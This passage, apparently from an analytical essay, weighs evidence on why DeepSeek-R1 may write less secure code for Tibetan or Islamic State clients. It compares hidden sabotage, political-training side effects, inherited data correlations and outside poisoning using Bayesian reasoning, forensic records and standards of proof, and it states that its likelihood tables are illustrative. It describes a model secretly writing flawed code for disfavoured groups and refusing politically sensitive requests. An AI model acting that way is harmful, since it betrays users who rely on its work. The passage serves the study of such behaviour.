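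The researchers then cleaned up such documents, turned them into answers to prompts, and fine-tuned three of the models on them. The highest rate of misaligned answers to test questions was 4.6%, in a case where a third of the answers were incoherent. When the researchers instead fine-tuned on new prompts and answers that a language model wrote, inspired by the same documents, the misalignment rate reached 10.4% with few incoherent answers. The same method applied to random documents produced a rate of only 4.0% in the same model. So both the content and the form of the documents mattered. Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational because they don't know whether these documents were in the models' original training data.

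A similar search for R1 might find thousands of web pages hostile to Uyghurs. That would show that such text was available to DeepSeek, but not that R1 was trained on it or that it affected the code R1 writes.

To make a proper investigation possible, a developer would need to keep more than the training text.

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The exact training files, their order, the settings and the software | Whether the disparity reappears when someone repeats the training |
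| Copies of the model from each stage | When the gap appeared, and what happens if only the later stages change |
| The source, supplier and date of each example | Whether suspicious examples came from one outsider |
| Pages that the filters discarded | Whether a filter removed most ordinary text about the group |
| The models that wrote or scored training data, with their own histories | Whether a trait could have passed through data that looks clean |
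| Labelling guidelines, contracts and approvals | Who chose the examples, and why |
| Test results, including those for abandoned versions | What the developer knew, and when |

Gao and colleagues note that developers of large models typically don't store the gradients from training, which take up too much space. But investigators can recalculate the gradients they need if the developer keeps the training data and regular copies of the model.

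A company that expects an accusation might alter its records. Inspectors could detect this if the company had published a hash of each file when it released the model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it would almost certainly change if anyone edited the file. Publishing the hashes would not require the company to reveal the data itself.

A hash can't show that the files are complete, because a company could leave out incriminating ones before computing it. Inspectors could check for this by using the records to train a new model, or at least to repeat the training that followed pretraining. Randomness in training would prevent an exact copy, but a disparity as large as the original should reappear over several runs. If it never did, the inspectors would have good reason to suspect that records were missing.

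## Combining the evidence in a worked assessment

Outsiders have none of these records for DeepSeek-R1, only its refusals, one incompletely reported study of its code, a failed attempt to repeat that study, and some facts about related models. Weighing this evidence requires asking how much more probable each piece would be under one explanation than under another.

### How much a piece of evidence counts

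The likelihood ratio answers that question with a number:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if A is true / probability of the evidence if B is true

A ratio above 1 favours A, a ratio below 1 favours B, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of a prosecutor who points out that only 3% of children who have not suffered abuse rock back and forth. If 3% of abused children rock too, the rocking is no evidence of abuse. Likewise, someone who argues that few accidents would make a model's code worse for Tibetans in particular also has to ask how often sabotage would produce a gap as small as R1's.

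Bayes' rule shows how evidence should change an opinion. In its odds form, it says:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a reader of CrowdStrike's study thinks there is a 75% chance that R1 writes worse code for Tibetan clients, which is odds of 3 to 1. The reader then learns that gersonkroiz and a colleague tried to repeat the result and failed, the first of several such attempts. An experiment of that size would miss a gap as large as CrowdStrike's about 72% of the time. If there were no gap, it would find nothing about 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.72 / 0.95, or about 0.76. Multiplying the odds by this ratio lowers them to about 2.3 to 1, which is a probability of 69%. The other attempts should lower it further, but this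 example uses 69%.

### What each kind of evidence can separate

The same calculation can compare the four possible origins of a disparity. This table shows which pairs of origins each kind of evidence can help distinguish.

| Evidence | Targeting from side effect | Targeting from inherited correlation | Side effect from inherited correlation | Outside planting from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
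| A measured disparity | No | No | No | No |
| Which groups it affects | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly |
| Refusals | Hardly | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly |
| The route inside the model | Partly | Partly | Partly | Weakly |
| The training data responsible | Well | Hardly | Well | Well |
| Records of decisions | Well | Well | Well | Partly |
| Conduct after notice | Weakly | Weakly | No | No |

Because a saboteur and a careless buyer can choose the same flawed programs, only records of decisions separate targeting from an inherited correlation well.

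Almost all the public evidence about R1 belongs to the first three rows. Nobody has published the internal test that could trace the cause of its insecure code, and DeepSeek has not released the data needed for retraining.

DeepSeek's conduct since the reports adds little evidence about intent. The company had not answered the Washington Post's request for comment when Tom's Hardware covered the story, but companies often stay silent whether or not they have something to hide. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports that a later model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, still refused at least one request to build a web application for a Falun Gong organisation, and that its reasoning mentioned China's ban on the group. The political refusals therefore continued, but that doesn't show whether anyone wanted the code to be insecure.

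### Weighing the case of DeepSeek-R1

We will assume for now that R1's code really is worse for Tibetans, and treat the four origins as rival explanations of the main cause. A saboteur who didn't care about being noticed could have made R1 leave a serious flaw in every program for a Tibetan client, but CrowdStrike found flaws in only about a quarter of them. The version of deliberate targeting worth testing is therefore that somebody wanted the flaws and took care to hide them.

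The numbers below are invented to show the method. Each is the probability of seeing the evidence if a given origin were the main cause of the gap.

| Evidence | Subtle targeting | Policy side effect | Inherited correlation | Outside planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 refuses many Falun Gong requests | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The drop in security is modest and affects only some answers | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
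| Code for Islamic State is worse too | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The distilled Llama model has the same bias | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four multiplied together | 0.112 | 0.162 | 0.072 | 0.048 |

The refusals suggest that DeepSeek trained some political attitude into R1. According to Slashdot's extract from the Washington Post, Western models also refuse to help Islamic State but readily help Falun Gong, so ordinary safety training is unlikely to explain why R1 refuses to help Falun Gong. A policy side effect requires R1 to have been trained into such an attitude. An inherited correlation still gets 0.4 in the table without that requirement, because DeepSeek could have trained the refusals on purpose while the insecure code came from somewhere else. Subtle targeting gets slightly less than a policy side effect because a saboteur would rather have R1 write flawed programs for Falun Gong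 than refuse to write any.

A modest drop in code quality is slightly more probable under subtle targeting, since a saboteur who wants to stay hidden has a reason to keep the gap small. The worse code for Islamic State favors an accidental explanation. If R1 writes worse code for anyone it has learned to see as bad, that one mechanism explains the gaps for both Tibetans and Islamic State. Someone who set out to harm Tibetans would have had no need to include Islamic State, so the Islamic State gap would probably need a separate cause.

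The distilled model has the same number in every column because it learned from R1's answers and could have picked up the bias regardless of what caused it in R1.

The combined evidence favours a policy side effect over an inherited correlation by 2.25 to 1 (0.162 / 0.072), a side effect over subtle targeting by only about 1.4 to 1, and subtle targeting over an inherited correlation by about 1.6 to 1. These ratios are all small, but the public evidence separates a side effect from an inherited correlation better than it separates either of them from carefully hidden sabotage.

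This is partly because the subtle version of targeting was adjusted to fit the evidence. Forensic scientists face the same problem in DNA cases. If a suspect's DNA matches a stain, the defence can always propose that an unknown person with the same genotype left it. The match is then equally probable under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio is 1. But the defence's explanation starts with low odds, because it is very unlikely that such a person exists and left the stain. Similarly, anyone who attributes R1's small gap to a very careful saboteur should give that explanation a lower starting probability than sabotage in general.

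### How far the starting point matters

The likelihoods have to be combined with a starting probability for each origin, called a prior. People disagree about priors, so it helps to try several. The three readers below accept the same likelihoods but start with different priors.

| Reader | Subtle targeting | Policy side effect | Inherited correlation | Outside planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that DeepSeek would do it | 5% → 5% | 50% → 69% | 40% → 24% | 5% → 2% |
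| Suspicious | 30% → 28% | 40% → 55% | 25% → 15% | 5% → 2% |
| Very suspicious | 60% → 57% | 25% → 35% | 10% → 6% | 5% → 2% |

The evidence makes all three readers more confident of a side effect and less confident of an inherited correlation, but it barely changes their opinions about deliberate targeting. Two people who disagree about whether DeepSeek sabotaged R1's code can therefore read everything public about the case and still disagree, without either making a mistake.

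Strong evidence would bring the readers' estimates closer together. Suppose someone found a document instructing the model to write flawed programs for Tibetans, and such a document was 100 times as probable under targeting as under the other origins. The first reader's probability of targeting would rise from 5% to about 84%, and the very suspicious reader's to more than 99%.

All these figures apply only if the gap is real. If the chance of that is 69%, as in the earlier example, the first reader's probability that R1 has a gap and that a policy side effect caused it is 0.69 × 0.69, or about 48%. CrowdStrike's favoured explanation would then be slightly less likely than not, even for a reader who finds it the most convincing of the four.

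### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, assuming a particular origin. British prosecutors wrongly treated evidence as independent in the case of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons died in 1996 and 1998. A paediatrician told the court that the chance of a cot death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and squared it to get about 1 in 73 million for two. But a family may have a genetic or environmental risk that affects both children, which makes a second death much more likely after a first. The jury convicted Clark of murder, and a court later overturned the conviction.

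The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simpler case, in which two security cameras point at the same spot. If a man who merely looks like the defendant walks past one, he will probably walk past the other, so the second recording adds almost no evidence that the defendant was there.

Several findings about R1's political behaviour may not be independent evidence. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found that R1's answers stood out on subjects sensitive in China but not on sensitive American ones. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* cites research that found Communist Party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism. Both findings fit a political policy, as do R1's refusals. Treating all three as independent, with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 each, would favour a side effect over an inherited correlation by more than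 11 to 1. If all three come from the same political training, the true ratio may be little more than 2.25.

News coverage makes this worse, because Slashdot, Tom's Hardware and CEIAS all describe the results of the same CrowdStrike study.

The table of likelihoods may count the same evidence twice. R1 refused only two groups, Falun Gong and Islamic State, and its code was worst for Islamic State. If the same disapproval causes the refusals and the bad code, the refusals already partly predict the Islamic State result. Leaving that row out lowers the likelihood ratio of a side effect to subtle targeting from 1.4 to almost exactly 1, so the case against a careful saboteur in this example rests entirely on the Islamic State result.

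A plausible explanation can also seem better supported than it is. CrowdStrike proposed emergent misalignment as an explanation after seeing R1's flaws, and nobody has yet trained a model on political attitudes alone and then measured the security of its code. The first reader's 69% for a policy side effect comes mostly from their starting estimate of 50%.

A comparison of newer models gives some reason to start with a lower estimate of intent. In May 2026, Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt mentioned a US government client, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%, while Claude's fell by 18%. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused politically sensitive requests much as the other Chinese models did, but its code was no worse for the US government. So a model can follow the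 Party line without writing worse code for a client its training might bias it against.

The comparison is loose, because the US government is not one of the groups in CrowdStrike's study, and the data are thin. Booz Allen scored 1,016 programs from five models and 27 descriptions of the client, or only seven or eight per combination if spread evenly. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused every China-related request in one test, but its chart shows average refusal rates of 80% or less. The result on Qwen does have some support. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US Contractor*, reports that the same model's code was 19% more likely to be hackable for a US defence contractor.

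### Standards of proof

Courts have standards for how sure they must be before they rule against someone. Some legal scholars translate these standards into probabilities, though judges rarely do. Most civil cases require a claim to be more likely than not, or above 50%. Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which might mean 90% or 95%. The "strong inference" of intent that the U.S. Supreme Court now requires in voting cases has no agreed number, but the phrase suggests that the evidence itself must point clearly towards intent.

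After allowing for doubt about whether the gap exists, the three readers' probabilities of deliberate targeting are about 3%, 19% and 39%, so none of them could find DeepSeek responsible for it under any of these standards.

If a larger audit removed that doubt, the very suspicious reader would be at 57%, enough for a civil case on a purely numerical view. But that reader started at 60%, so the verdict would rest on prior suspicion, which the evidence had not increased. Philosophers discuss a similar problem in which a bus hits a woman, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that one company owns 80% of the buses in town. Most people think she should not win a case against the company on that figure alone, although 80% is well above 50%. It would be no fairer to hold DeepSeek responsible because of a general belief about what Chinese companies do. A "strong inference" rule rightly prevents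 this because it bases the verdict on the evidence rather than on how suspicious the judge was beforehand.

### Different decisions need different confidence

How sure one needs to be depends on the cost of each possible mistake. If p is the probability that the relevant claim is true, acting on it has the lower expected cost when:

p / (1 − p) > cost of acting wrongly / cost of wrongly failing to act

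Suppose a Tibetan bank is choosing between R1 and a similar coding model at about the same price. Avoiding R1 unnecessarily would cost the bank little, but using it could expose customers' data. The costs in this table are again only illustrative.

| Decision | What has to be true | Cost of acting wrongly, compared with wrongly failing to act | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank avoids R1 | The gap is real | One ninth | 10% |
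| A regulator orders DeepSeek to investigate and repair the gap | The gap is real | Equal | 50% |
| A court punishes DeepSeek for sabotage | Someone there intended the harm | Nine times | 90% |

Because there is a 69% chance that the gap is real, the bank should avoid R1 and the regulator could reasonably demand a repair, even without knowing why the gap exists. None of the three readers could come close to justifying the penalty.

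A false accusation of sabotage could ruin a company's business abroad and cast suspicion on innocent engineers. It could also discourage developers from releasing their models' weights, and outsiders could test R1 so thoroughly only because DeepSeek had published them. But missing real sabotage could be worse, because the saboteur could do it again.

Precautions reduce the harm from unproven sabotage without adding to the harm from false accusations. If Tibetan organisations avoid R1 and auditors test its successors, a saboteur can do much less damage, even if nobody ever proves what happened. That makes it easier to justify waiting for strong evidence before accusing anyone.

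Booz Allen also separates these questions. It says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, but still recommends banning Chinese models from US government systems and critical infrastructure. These positions are consistent, but the ban would cover every Chinese model, including Kimi, whose code did not get worse for the US government. The code tests alone therefore can't justify the ban, and Booz Allen also relies on the models' refusals and on China's control over its AI companies. Booz Allen is a government contractor that promotes its own tools for testing foreign models, so it may benefit if officials take its advice.

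In October 2026 the United States banned federal civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products, as SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports. The Department of Homeland Security also told agencies to remove other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. A government can reasonably ban products based on a modest probability of serious harm, so the ban should not count as further evidence that DeepSeek sabotaged anyone's code.
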